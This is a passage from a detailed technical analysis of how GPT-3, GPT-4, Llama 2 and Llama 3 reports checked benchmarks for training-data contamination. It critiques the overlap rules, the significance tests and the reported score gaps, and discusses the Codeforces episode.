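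Singh and colleagues found that the larger models in Meta's Llama 1 family seemed to gain less from contamination than the smaller ones on TriviaQA, HellaSwag, PIQA and COPA (a test of cause and effect). They suggest that the larger models already did so well on these tests that memorized answers could add little. They describe the curves for the different model sizes as quite similar on PIQA and HellaSwag, so any difference in gain there was small.

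Meta's figures for Llama 2 show how this can affect the check. With HellaSwag items flagged at 20% overlap or more, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 89.5% on flagged items and 80.0% on clean ones, a gap of 9.5 points. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 81.3% and 70.5%, a gap of 10.8. The gap was smaller for the larger model, so the check gives no sign of memorization. But measured by errors, the larger model had the greater advantage on flagged items, because its error rate there was 53% of its rate on clean items, compared with 63% for the smaller model.

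The opposite problem can arise when the small model is weak. On the humanities part of MMLU, the gap was 20.5 points for the larger Llama 2 model and 14.1 for the smaller. The extra 6.4 points may come from memorization, but the smaller model's gap may also understate the difference in difficulty. That model answered only 40.8% of the clean questions correctly, when guessing among four options would give 25%, and a model that often has to guess benefits less from easy questions.

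These results weaken Brown and colleagues' argument about PIQA. GPT-3 scored 89.9% on PIQA's flagged items, and PIQA is one of the benchmarks on which Singh and colleagues saw no greater gain in larger models. GPT-3 and the smaller model could have had similar drops on the clean subset even if both had memorized answers. Singh and colleagues' evidence doesn't show whether they did either, because EPG can't distinguish memorized items from easy ones.

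## GPT-4: three random 50-character samples per question

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's size or the contents of its training data, so nobody outside the company can repeat its overlap check. It includes three tables of overlap figures, which was more than most developers published. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the flagship models of 30 developers and found that only nine, including OpenAI, had released either their training data or usable overlap figures.

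Most of the tests were exams written for people, such as the bar exam, the LSAT for law school applicants and the AP exams that American high-school students take for college credit. OpenAI used official past exams and practice exams from study guides it bought.

### How the rule flags a question

Singh and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not keep its GPT-3 rule. The new one compares characters instead of words:

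1. A program deletes all spaces and symbols from the test questions and the pre-training data, leaving only letters and digits. "What is 3 + 4?" becomes "Whatis34".

2. It picks three strings of 50 characters at random from each question. Without spaces, 50 characters is about ten or eleven English words. If the question is shorter than that, the program uses all of it.

3. If any of the three strings occurs in any training document, the question is flagged.

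4. OpenAI removes the flagged questions and calculates a clean score from the rest.

Deleting spaces and symbols lets the check find copies with a different layout. It also makes "3 + 4" and "3 − 4" identical, so two different math problems can match.

The strings come from the question or its accompanying passage. The check ignores answers and sometimes multiple-choice options, which OpenAI acknowledges may add false positives. Complete copies usually include the answers. *Infini-gram mini* examined test items with at least 80% of their 50-character strings in a corpus. Across three large corpora, it found the question and answer together, exactly as in the benchmark, for 58% to 83% of these items, and the question without any answer for 11% to 30%. But the GPT-4 check flags an item if just one string matches, so it also flags items with far less overlap.

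The check covered only the pre-training data. OpenAI then trained GPT-4 further on human ratings of its answers, and the exam scores come from this later version. OpenAI writes that the later data was much smaller and unlikely to contain any particular question, but that it "did not check explicitly". The multiple-choice results are mildly reassuring, because the model averaged 73.7% before this training and 74.0% after it, and a large leak of exam answers should have raised the average by more. But scores on individual exams changed a lot, with AP Chemistry rising from 58.3% to 71.7% and AP Microeconomics falling from 90.0% to 76.7%.

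### The chance of missing an overlap

Three samples can easily miss a partial overlap. Let f be the share of a question's possible 50-character strings that occur somewhere in the training data. One random string misses the overlap with probability 1 − f, so three independent samples all miss it with probability:

P(miss) = (1 − f)³

| Share of strings in the training data (f) | Chance that all three samples miss |
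|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.8% |

The rule therefore finds nearly all complete copies but only about half of the questions that have a fifth of their strings in the data. The missed questions stay in the clean subset and make the EPG too small. This partial overlap may well matter, because Singh and colleagues saw the clearest effects at low thresholds.

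Small edits can have the same effect. If a web page copies a question of 150 letters, or about 30 words, but changes one five-letter word in the middle, 47 of the 101 possible strings avoid the changed word, and the rule misses the copy 15% of the time. If the page changes two words, one a third of the way through and the other two-thirds, every possible string contains a changed letter and the rule can never flag the question. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an AI Snake Oil newsletter post critical of the exam results, calls the method brittle because it could miss a copy with new names and numbers.

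Because the samples are random, two questions with the same overlap can also end up in different groups, and a second run would flag a somewhat different set. *Infini-gram mini* avoids this by testing a string at every word of the item.

### The exam scores

For each exam, OpenAI published the lower of two scores, the score on all questions and the clean score. This is a sensible precaution, but for the full model, which can also read images, it lowered only one of the 34 exam scores, SAT Math, from 710 to 700. On the LSAT, the clean score was higher (169 versus 163), so OpenAI published 163.

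The rule flagged every essay question in GRE Writing, AP English Language and AP English Literature, so the precaution could not work for these exams because they had no clean score.

The detailed table has 49 rows and lists the exams' multiple-choice and free-response sections separately. The rows below show the range of results. Scores are percentages of the maximum, and the subset gap is calculated from the other columns.

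| Exam | Questions | Flagged | All items | Clean items | Flagged items | Subset gap | "Degradation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKSAP (medical knowledge) | 1,080 | 18.52% | 74.72 | 75.11 | 73.00 | −2.1 | 0.52% |
| LSAT | 100 | 39.00% | 76.00 | 83.61 | 64.10 | −19.5 | 10.01% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 35.00% | 82.50 | 88.46 | 71.43 | −17.0 | 7.23% |
| AP English Literature, multiple choice | 55 | 81.82% | 72.73 | 60.00 | 75.56 | 15.6 | −17.50% |
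| AP Macroeconomics, multiple choice | 30 | 13.33% | 76.67 | 73.08 | 100.00 | 26.9 | −4.68% |
| AMC 12 (mathematics competition) | 25 | 4.00% | 40.00 | 41.67 | 0.00 | −41.7 | 4.17% |
| AP Calculus BC, free response | 6 | 0.00% | 50.00 | 50.00 | none | none | 0.00% |

MKSAP, a self-assessment program for doctors, is by far the largest exam in the table. GPT-4 scored 2.1 points lower on the exam's 200 flagged questions than on the 880 clean ones, though chance alone could shift that difference by several points either way.

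The zero for AP Calculus BC is little evidence of how contamination affects scores, because there were no flagged questions to compare. It is also unsurprising, because OpenAI took the AP free-response questions from the 2022 exams, and nearly all of GPT-4's pre-training data dates from September 2021 or earlier.

But the rule flagged 19 of the 66 AP free-response questions, including all six in the two English exams. GPT-4's training data included a small amount of later material, which might explain a few of these flags. More likely, the new questions contain older text, since AP essay questions repeat standard instructions from year to year and the literature exam quotes published poems and fiction. If so, most of the flags are false positives of the kind the GPT-3 team found in its reading tests.

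### What the "degradation" column measures

According to the table's caption, degradation is the clean percentage minus the flagged percentage. The numbers don't fit that definition. For MKSAP it would give 75.11 − 73.00 = 2.11, but the column has 0.52%. The figures fit a different formula:

degradation = (clean score − overall score) / overall score

For MKSAP, this is (75.11 − 74.72) / 74.72, or 0.52%. For the LSAT, it is 10.01%, which matches the table. The caption's definition would give 19.51.

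Brown and colleagues used the same measure for GPT-3. A negative value means the score drops when the flagged questions are removed, as it would if memorized answers had inflated the score.

The mistake matters to anyone who reads the column as the difference in accuracy between flagged and unflagged questions. On AP Macroeconomics, GPT-4 correctly answered all four flagged questions and 73% of the others, a 27-point gap that appears in the column as −4.68%. OpenAI describes the degradation as generally small, but it would be small for any exam with few flagged questions.

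### As often positive as negative

OpenAI concludes from this table that contamination is "not a substantive confounder", because the degradation is usually small and as often positive as negative. The signs in the degradation column are split almost evenly, with 17 negative values, 15 positive ones, nine zeros and eight blanks. Eight of the nine zeros are for exams with no flagged questions.

Many of the signs carry almost no information, however. In 17 of the 32 rows with a positive or negative value, the smaller group has fewer than ten questions, and in ten rows it has only one. The rule flagged one multiple-choice question in each of AP Biology, AP Microeconomics and AP Art History. GPT-4 got all three right, so those rows are negative. The two AMC competitions also had one flagged question each, and GPT-4 got both wrong, so those rows are positive. Counting signs gives each of these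 rows the same weight as MKSAP.

Weighting each exam by its number of flagged questions is fairer. The 26 multiple-choice rows with a nonzero value contain 520 flagged questions. GPT-4 would have answered about five more of these correctly if it had done as well on them as on the clean questions in the same exam, so on average it scored about one percentage point lower on flagged questions. This supports OpenAI's conclusion better than the count of signs does, although MKSAP alone supplies 200 of the 520 questions.

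The average could still hide inflation if the flagged questions were harder to begin with, and the LSAT results suggest that they sometimes were. GPT-4 scored 19.5 points lower on the LSAT's flagged questions, and seeing a question in training is unlikely to make a model that much worse at it. Stock phrases may be part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues searched the Pile, a public training corpus, for text from various tests and found the phrase "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of the", which has 58 letters and is typical of the LSAT's logic puzzles. If a 150-letter question contains this phrase, 9 of its 101 possible 50-character strings lie inside the phrase, and three random samples would include at least one of them about 24% of the time. If GPT-4 was worse at logic puzzles than at reading questions, such matches would add difficult items that the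 model had never seen to the flagged group. OpenAI did not publish the matching strings, so this is a guess.

AP English Literature had the opposite result: GPT-4 scored 15.6 points higher on the flagged questions. Memorization could explain this, or GPT-4 could be better at questions about famous texts, which are also the most likely to appear online. The differences on the two exams largely cancel out in the average, but that doesn't show that contamination had no effect on either exam.

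### The academic benchmarks

OpenAI applied the same check to the standard benchmarks, using a random sample of 1,000 items for each one except HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems.

| Benchmark | Flagged | All items | Clean items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 0.6% | 86.4 | not given |
| WinoGrande | about 0.9% | 87.5 | not given |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | about 1% | 92.0 | not given |
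| ARC, challenge part | about 3.4% | 96.3 | not given |
| DROP | about 21% | 82.5 (sample) | 82.8 (sample) |
| HumanEval | 25% | 67.0 | 65.6 |

The missing clean scores matter little, since the rule flagged so few items in those benchmarks. OpenAI did not check HellaSwag for contamination because it tested GPT-4 on a privately held set of questions. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on that set, close to its 95.6% on the public questions, which OpenAI had deliberately kept out of training.

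The MMLU figure is surprisingly low. *Infini-gram mini* found that 13.2% of sampled MMLU questions had at least 80% of their strings in the Pile, which dates from 2020. The share was 27.7% in DCLM-baseline, a larger corpus with text up to 2022. Checking only three strings per question can't explain GPT-4's lower figure, because that rule misses fewer than 1% of questions with that much overlap. OpenAI may have removed MMLU from the training data, as it did with HellaSwag, or the sources OpenAI used may have contained fewer copies.

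HumanEval has the only noticeable drop. The scores imply that GPT-4 solved about 71% of the flagged problems and 66% of the clean ones, a subset gap of nearly 6 points and an EPG of 1.4. Programmers wrote these problems by hand, so the high overlap probably comes from later copies, stock phrases or both. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that a standard definition of prime numbers in HumanEval also appears in the Pile.

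On DROP, the clean score was slightly higher than the overall score for the same sample. The GPT-4 check includes the passages, so the overlap may be only in them, as it was for GPT-3.

The check found one serious leak. Parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, had accidentally ended up in the training data, so OpenAI left that benchmark out of its results. OpenAI also deliberately trained GPT-4 on some of the practice problems published with GSM8K. These are separate from the test questions, so a low flagged share for GSM8K doesn't mean the model was new to that type of problem. OpenAI marked the GSM8K score with an asterisk and advised readers to treat it as partly the result of benchmark-specific training.

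### The Codeforces episode

In March 2023, shortly after GPT-4's release, the programmer Horace He tried the model on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. GPT-4 solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the problems' age had made no difference, the chance of all ten successes falling on the older problems would be about 1 in 185,000.

AI Snake Oil then tested problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published before September 5 but none published after September 12, which closely matches its training cutoff. The model also produced a link to a problem's contest when given only the problem's title, although the round number was off by one.

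These results don't contradict the overlap tables. OpenAI had calculated GPT-4's Codeforces rating from ten recent contests, not the older problems, and the rule flagged none of the contest problems. The rating was 392, below the 5th percentile of human competitors. OpenAI made no state-of-the-art claim on Codeforces, although Zhang and colleagues describe the episode as exposing one.

The episode showed how much GPT-4's success could depend on whether a problem was older than its training data. The substring check could not have shown this on Codeforces, because there were no flagged problems to compare with the clean ones. On the exams, the largest differences came from small groups of questions and went in both directions. The programming results therefore cast doubt on any general claim that GPT-4 gained little from material it had seen, but they don't show that the exam scores were inflated.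 A published program can be reproduced whole, while many exam questions may have appeared online without their answers.

Ten problems per group is a small test, and the recent problems might have been harder than the older ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) followed up in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* with 8,116 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023. They counted how often public GitHub repositories mentioned each problem, as a rough measure of how widely it had spread. They estimated how this count and the problem's official difficulty rating were related to the share of test cases that GPT-4's program passed.

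For problems from before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the GitHub count raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test case by 4.5%, at equal difficulty. For later problems, the increase was 0.0%. If popular problems were easier in some way that the ratings missed, the relationship should have continued after the cutoff. Roberts and colleagues take its disappearance as strong evidence of contamination, but note that some other change over time could be responsible. One of their tests found no evidence of memorization, as GPT-4 was no better at giving the titles of problems mentioned more often on GitHub.

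For *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI tested its o1 model on Codeforces contests held after the cutoffs for both pre-training and later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. OpenAI also searched the training data for similar problems using embeddings, numerical representations of text that can match a paraphrase as well as a copy. AI Snake Oil had recommended embeddings in its criticism of the GPT-4 check. On these contests, o1 reached a rating of 1673, better than 89% of human competitors.

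## Llama 2: four subsets and a significance test

OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 reports list differences between subsets but don't calculate how large a difference chance alone could produce. Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2, a family of models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, added a significance test. The report's appendix also scores overlap token by token and uses two thresholds instead of one.

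### Counting matched tokens

Meta put each test item in the prompt format used in the test and converted it to tokens. A token counts as contaminated if it lies in a run of more than 10 tokens that also occurs in the training data. The item's contamination score is the share of its tokens that are contaminated. Checking all 2 trillion training tokens took about seven hours on roughly 1,500 processor cores.

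A matching run may contain up to four mismatched tokens, but none among its first 10 tokens and none at its end. Suppose a web page contains a copy of a 60-token question with only the 30th token changed. The run continues past the change and covers the whole question. If the changed token is the fifth instead, the run starts after it and covers the last 55 tokens, for a score of 0.92. A single change can still reduce a short question's score to zero. If the 10th token of a 19-token question is changed, only nine matching tokens remain on each side, which is too few to start a run.

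As with PaLM's rule, the matches can come from many documents. Meta therefore repeated the analysis with a minimum match length, L, of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens. For each benchmark that seemed to benefit from contamination, it reported the largest L at which the effect still appeared, which was 40 for HellaSwag and 50 for MMLU.

An item shorter than L tokens can never match, so at L = 50 a perfect copy of a 45-token question counts as clean. When L is large, the exact value of a low threshold also hardly matters. A run of 40 tokens is at least 20% of any item up to 200 tokens long, so for most items a single match reaches a 20% threshold.

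### Two thresholds, four subsets

Meta divided each benchmark twice, at 20% and at 80%:

| Subset | Share of the item's tokens that are contaminated |
|---|---|
| Clean | below 20% |
| Not clean | 20% or more |
| Not dirty | below 80% |
| Dirty | 80% or more |

The first two subsets together make up the whole benchmark, as do the last two. The "not clean" subset contains the items flagged at the 20% threshold, and the "dirty" subset contains those flagged at 80%.

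Meta acknowledged that the subsets might differ for reasons unrelated to contamination, so it required two results together as evidence that contamination had raised a model's scores. The model had to average lower on the cleanest items than on the rest of the benchmark, and higher on the dirtiest items than on the rest.

A selection difference can still meet both requirements, if the most widely copied questions are also the easiest.

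### Why four tests are only two

For each subset, Meta calculated:

Z = (subset mean − expected mean) / standard error

The expected mean is the score on the whole benchmark, which is also the average score of random subsets of the same size. The standard error measures how far the mean of such a subset typically lies from that score. If a threshold divided the items at random, Z would be above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time. Meta considered a benchmark affected only if all four values of Z exceeded 2 in absolute value.

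This looks like four separate hurdles, but each subset's complement is also on the list, and the two means are tied together. Suppose a threshold divides N items into one subset with n items and mean score A, and another with N − n items and mean score B. Let m be the mean of the whole benchmark. Then:

nA + (N − n)B = Nm

B − m = −[n / (N − n)] × (A − m)

If one subset scores above the benchmark's mean, the other has to score below it by a fixed multiple.

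The standard errors are tied together in the same way. A subset cannot contain the same item twice, so the right comparison is with random draws without replacement. For such draws, Li and Ding (2016), in *General forms of finite population central limit theorems*, give the variance of the mean as v(1/n − 1/N), where v is the variance of the individual item scores. The standard errors (SE) are therefore:

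SE(A) = √[v(N − n) / (nN)]

SE(B) = √[vn / ((N − n)N)] = [n / (N − n)] × SE(A)

Dividing B − m by SE(B) cancels the factor n / (N − n) and leaves:

Z(B) = −Z(A)

The two values are always equal in size and opposite in sign. If the clean subset passes, the "not clean" subset must pass too, and the same goes for "not dirty" and "dirty". Meta's rule therefore amounts to one test at the 20% threshold and one at the 80% threshold.

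Even these two overlap, because every dirty item is also "not clean". With random labels, a benchmark would pass both tests by chance between 1 time in 22 and 1 time in 480, depending on how many items the two flagged groups share. It would pass four independent tests by chance only about 1 time in 230,000. Trying five values of L makes a false alarm more likely.

### A standard error that is too large

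Meta's published Z values differ in magnitude. For the 70-billion-parameter model on HellaSwag, Z is −5.73 for the clean subset and 9.56 for its complement. These figures fit a simpler standard error, σ/√n, where σ is the square root of v. That formula is correct for independent draws from a very large population, but here the subset can make up most of the population.

A clean subset with 95% of the items can hardly differ from the whole benchmark, because it nearly is the whole benchmark. The without-replacement formula allows for this and σ/√n doesn't. The two are related by:

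Z with σ/√n = Z without replacement × √(1 − n/N)

If 90% of the items are clean, the square root is 0.32, so the clean subset reaches a Z of 2 only when the correct value is at least 6.3. If 99% are clean, the correct value must be at least 20.

In some cases a benchmark can't fail the contamination check. If a model scores 70% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, 50 of them flagged, the most extreme possible result is that it answers all 50 flagged questions correctly and 650 of the 950 clean ones (68.4%). With σ/√n as the standard error, the clean subset's Z is −1.06, so under Meta's rule there would be insufficient evidence of contamination. The formula for sampling without replacement gives a Z of −4.75.

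### HellaSwag and the humanities questions

Meta found an effect on HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU, and also on MMLU as a whole for the 70-billion-parameter model. It gave no MMLU-wide figures for the 7-billion-parameter model. The table combines each subset with its complement. Scores are percentages, with the number of items in parentheses. The last column gives the published Z values corrected with the formula above. In every row, the two corrected values agree to within about 0.15.

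| Benchmark and model | Threshold | Below threshold | Flagged | Subset gap | Published Z | Corrected Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, 70B | 20% | 80.0 (7,391) | 89.5 (2,651) | 9.5 | −5.73, 9.56 | ±11.1 |
| HellaSwag, 70B | 80% | 81.6 (9,194) | 92.2 (848) | 10.6 | −2.27, 7.42 | ±7.8 |
| HellaSwag, 7B | 20% | 70.5 (7,391) | 81.3 (2,651) | 10.8 | −5.46, 9.17 | ±10.7 |
| HellaSwag, 7B | 80% | 72.4 (9,194) | 83.7 (848) | 11.3 | −2.06, 6.84 | ±7.1 |
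| MMLU humanities, 70B | 20% | 62.2 (3,996) | 82.7 (709) | 20.5 | −4.08, 9.71 | ±10.5 |
| MMLU humanities, 70B | 80% | 62.7 (4,185) | 85.8 (520) | 23.1 | −3.50, 9.80 | ±10.5 |
| MMLU humanities, 7B | 20% | 40.8 (3,996) | 54.9 (709) | 14.1 | −2.75, 6.50 | ±7.1 |
| MMLU humanities, 7B | 80% | 41.1 (4,185) | 56.9 (520) | 15.8 | −2.25, 6.49 | ±6.8 |
| MMLU overall, 70B | 20% | 68.0 (11,862) | 73.5 (2,180) | 5.5 | −2.00, 4.64 | ±5.1 |
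| MMLU overall, 70B | 80% | 67.7 (12,506) | 78.2 (1,536) | 10.5 | −2.75, 7.87 | ±8.3 |

Chance can't plausibly explain gaps with corrected Z values this large, yet several of them barely passed Meta's test. For MMLU overall, the published Z for the clean subset is −2.00, right at the test's limit, but the correct formula gives about −5.

Meta attributed the MMLU-wide effect to the humanities questions, and its figures support this. Subtracting the humanities rows from the overall rows leaves 9,337 questions in other subjects. On these, the larger model scored lower on the items flagged at the 20% threshold (about 69%) than on the clean ones (71%). At the 80% threshold, it scored about 4 points higher on the flagged items. Meta's standard requires both comparisons to point to contamination, so there is insufficient evidence of an effect outside the humanities.

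For the larger model, the EPG at the 20% threshold is 2.5 points on HellaSwag, 3.1 on the humanities questions and 0.9 on MMLU overall.

Meta also wrote that the 70-billion-parameter model appeared to have gained more from contamination than the 7-billion-parameter one. This fits the results on the humanities questions but not on HellaSwag, where the larger model has the smaller gap. The larger model's Z values on HellaSwag are higher only because its standard errors are smaller, since right-or-wrong scores have less variance at a mean accuracy of 82% than at 73%. Z measures how surprising a gap would be under random labelling, so it can't be used to rank models by how much they gained.

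The original table also has an easily misread column, which gives the average contamination score within each subset. *CLEAN-EVAL* (2023), a paper on testing contaminated models, cites it as showing that contamination in MMLU reached 94.4%. That figure is the average share of contaminated tokens in the dirty items, which make up 11% of MMLU (1,536 of 14,042 items). The same paper gives 89.9% as the "dirty rate" of PIQA for GPT-3, but that is GPT-3's score on the flagged items.

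### The benchmarks without results

Meta concluded that no other dataset appeared to have benefited from contamination at any value of L, and omitted the results for those datasets. The other benchmarks in its evaluation included PIQA, TriviaQA, SQuAD, BoolQ, GSM8K and HumanEval.

This negative finding is much weaker than the positive ones. If a benchmark had a correct Z of 5 at both thresholds and 90% of its items fell below each threshold, the published values for the larger subsets would have been about 1.6, and Meta would have listed the benchmark as unaffected. Effects are even harder to detect on small benchmarks. Llama 2's largest model solved 49 of HumanEval's 164 problems (29.9%). At least 16 problems would have had to be dirty for the "not dirty" subset to pass the test, even if the model had solved every dirty problem.

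Without the omitted figures, nobody can tell which benchmarks had similar scores in all subsets and which had a real difference that the oversized standard error hid. Each subset's item count and average score would be enough to redo the test. Even a correct test might have missed the effect of contamination, since Jiang and colleagues applied the four subsets to a deliberately contaminated model and saw no clear advantage for the dirty items.

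### The same thresholds in open training data

Meta did not release Llama 2's training data, but other researchers have applied the Llama 2 thresholds to public datasets. For *DataComp-LM*, a project that compares ways of selecting training text, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 280 billion tokens from DCLM-baseline. They counted tokens in runs of 10 or more shared by the benchmark and the training data, then compared the model's score on each full benchmark with its score on the "not dirty" and "clean" items.

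Removing the dirty items barely changed the scores. On BoolQ and SQuAD, where the rule flagged many items, the model did slightly better without them. Removing everything at or above 20% also had little effect on most scores, including MMLU's. HellaSwag was the notable exception, as it had been for Llama 2.

Because their training data was available, Li and colleagues could test whether overlap had caused the higher scores. They searched DCLM-baseline for pages containing a test question and at least one of its answer options, deleted the matching text and retrained the model. Its HellaSwag score rose from 77.9% to 78.4%, and its MMLU score from 51.8% to 52.7%. If memorized items had caused the HellaSwag difference, the score should have dropped.

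This suggests that the flagged HellaSwag items were simply easier for that model, and it makes the same explanation more plausible for Llama 2. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Llama 2's largest model had ten times as many parameters and was trained on about seven times as much text. The deletion rule also differed from the rule that flagged the items, so some partial copies may have remained, and the team could not study in depth how much scores vary between training runs. Li and colleagues doubted both thresholds, since 20% may flag many harmless items and 80% may miss contaminated ones.

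*Infini-gram mini* searched 83 terabytes of internet text for its 50-character strings and applied the same two thresholds, but it did not compare scores. Its online table of results, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, lists the percentage of dirty items for DCLM-baseline and for successive 2025 releases of Common Crawl. The selection below includes the last three releases in the table.

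| Benchmark | DCLM-baseline | Release 2025-18 | Release 2025-21 | Release 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 40.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| ARC, challenge part | 34.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| GSM8K | 0.4 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 16.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| HellaSwag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GSM8K went from almost clean to three-quarters contaminated, then most of the way back, over three successive releases. The crawler probably picked up one or a few pages containing most of the test set. Contamination of MGSM, which contains translated GSM8K questions, rose from 0.8% to 72.8% and then fell to 6.0% over the same releases. A developer's contamination rate can therefore depend heavily on which crawls it used.

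The HellaSwag row shows how much the matching rule matters even when the thresholds stay the same. Meta counted 8.4% of HellaSwag items as dirty in its own training data, while Infini-gram mini found almost none in any corpus it searched. The training data differed, but Meta also matched the whole formatted item and tolerated four mismatches, whereas Infini-gram mini requires exact matches and, for language-understanding tests, checks only the passage or context.

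## Llama 3: choosing the threshold by its effect on scores

The contamination analyses for GPT-3, PaLM, GPT-4 and Llama 2 used fixed thresholds, although Meta had already used scores to choose which match length to report for Llama 2. In 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* used scores to choose the threshold too. For each benchmark, it uses the threshold with the largest statistically significant EPG across the models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

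The method, called the Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM), comes from Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta. No independent labels show which test items are contaminated, so they judge an overlap rule by its effect on scores. In their view, a good rule flags the items on which the model had an unfair advantage, and a large EPG indicates that it has.

### Four measures, seven models

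Singh and colleagues compared four ways of calculating the contamination score:

| Measure | Contamination score | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram match | share of the item's n-grams that occur in the training data | PaLM |
| Token match | share of its tokens that lie in any matching n-gram | Llama 3 |
| Token extend | the same, but a match can continue past a few mismatched tokens | Llama 2 |
| Longest match | share of its tokens in the single longest match | new |

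Scoring by the longest match avoids adding up short matches from unrelated documents. If a 60-token math problem contains three separate matches of 10 tokens each, its token-match score is 0.5, but its longest-match score is 0.17.

The study covered 13 benchmarks and seven models: four Llama 1 models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and three models from the open Pythia family with 1.4 to 12 billion. The Llama models share the same training data, and the Pythia models trained on the Pile. The team varied the minimum match length (8, 10, 13 or 20 tokens), how often a match had to occur in the training data and how many mismatches it could contain. For multiple-choice benchmarks, they added the correct answer to the question before searching for matches.

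For every threshold, they divided the EPG by a standard error:

z = EPG / (σ/√n)

Here n is the number of clean items and σ is the standard deviation of the item scores. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" uses the threshold with the highest z, chosen separately for each model and benchmark. If two thresholds give the same EPG, this rule picks the one that flags fewer items.

Singh and colleagues also plotted the EPG against the share of items flagged. Lowering the threshold moves more items out of the clean subset. The line rises when the model does better on the newly flagged items than on the clean subset as a whole. They interpret a rising line as a sign of real contamination and a falling line as a sign of false positives.

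### Larger effects than earlier reports found

For the largest Llama 1 model, the EPG was about 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below people. It was at least 10 points on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The Pythia models had much smaller EPGs, roughly 2 to 8 points. No measure showed a significant effect for any model on COPA, SIQA (questions about social situations) or a set of programming-contest problems.

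The longest match was the most reliable measure. It yielded a significant EPG in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other measures, and was the only one to yield a significant EPG on GSM8K, MATH or MBPP. It did worse than the others on HellaSwag and, to a lesser degree, PIQA.

Requiring matches longer than 8 tokens lowered the EPG on almost every benchmark, but 8 was the shortest length Singh and colleagues tried, so a shorter one might have raised it. Allowing mismatches, as Meta had done for Llama 2, made almost no difference, because it barely changed which items scored highest (the rank correlations were all at least 0.978).

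Singh and colleagues conclude that many earlier reports, including those on GPT-3 and PaLM, underestimated the effect of contamination, mostly by missing contaminated items. This is plausible, but part of the difference comes from choosing the threshold with the largest EPG. On the same model and with the same overlap measure, that threshold can't give a smaller estimate than one fixed in advance, whether or not the extra points come from contamination.

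### Meta's results for Llama 3

For each item, Meta calculated the share of tokens that lay in an 8-gram from the training data. This measure is the token match. Singh and colleagues instead recommend the longest match to anyone who uses only one measure. The table lists every benchmark with a published estimate.

| Benchmark | Flagged | EPG, 8B | EPG, 70B | EPG, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 99% | 2.4 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
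| AGIEval | 98% | 8.5 | 19.9 | 16.3 |
| BoolQ | 96% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| WorldSense | 73% | −3.1 | −0.4 | 3.9 |
| SIQA | 63% | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 30% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 21% | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
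| Winogrande | 6% | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| MATH | 1% | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| SQuAD | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Meta identified PIQA and HellaSwag as benchmarks with high contamination and a high EPG. The largest model scored 85.6% overall on PIQA, so an EPG of 8.1 points implies about 77.5% on the clean items and 92% on the flagged ones.

On Natural Questions, which consists of questions people typed into Google, the rule flagged 52% of the items, but the estimated performance gain (EPG) from contamination was almost zero. A small EPG is more informative here than it would be with a fixed threshold, because Meta looked for the threshold with the largest effect and still found very little. Contamination could still have inflated the score if the flagged questions were harder to begin with.

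The "flagged" column shows how many items the chosen threshold flags, so a benchmark with plenty of overlap but no measurable effect on scores can look clean. SQuAD's 0%, for example, doesn't mean that its items were absent from the training data. Meta writes that low thresholds flagged many items in SQuAD and MATH, but without any gain in score.

The Winogrande row is puzzling because its EPG is negative for all three models. A threshold that flags nothing gives an EPG of zero, so a search for the largest EPG should never produce a negative value. Meta doesn't explain the discrepancy.

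Meta left the entries for DROP, RACE, HumanEval, MBPP, MMLU and MMLU-Pro blank. It says an estimate can fail because the clean or contaminated group has too few items, or because the EPG changes erratically with the threshold. For the last four benchmarks, 8-gram overlap gave such high contamination scores that even higher thresholds produced no usable estimate. Measuring the longest match instead might have helped, since Singh and colleagues had used it to find a significant effect on MMLU and HumanEval in all seven of their models and on MBPP in four.

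An MMLU figure in a later audit doesn't fill this gap, because it is based on an assumed effect rather than a measured one. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) report an EPG of 4 points and cite ConTAM as their method. But they obtained the figure by multiplying the model's accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by 0.4, without comparing scores on flagged and clean questions.

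### How chance produces a large EPG

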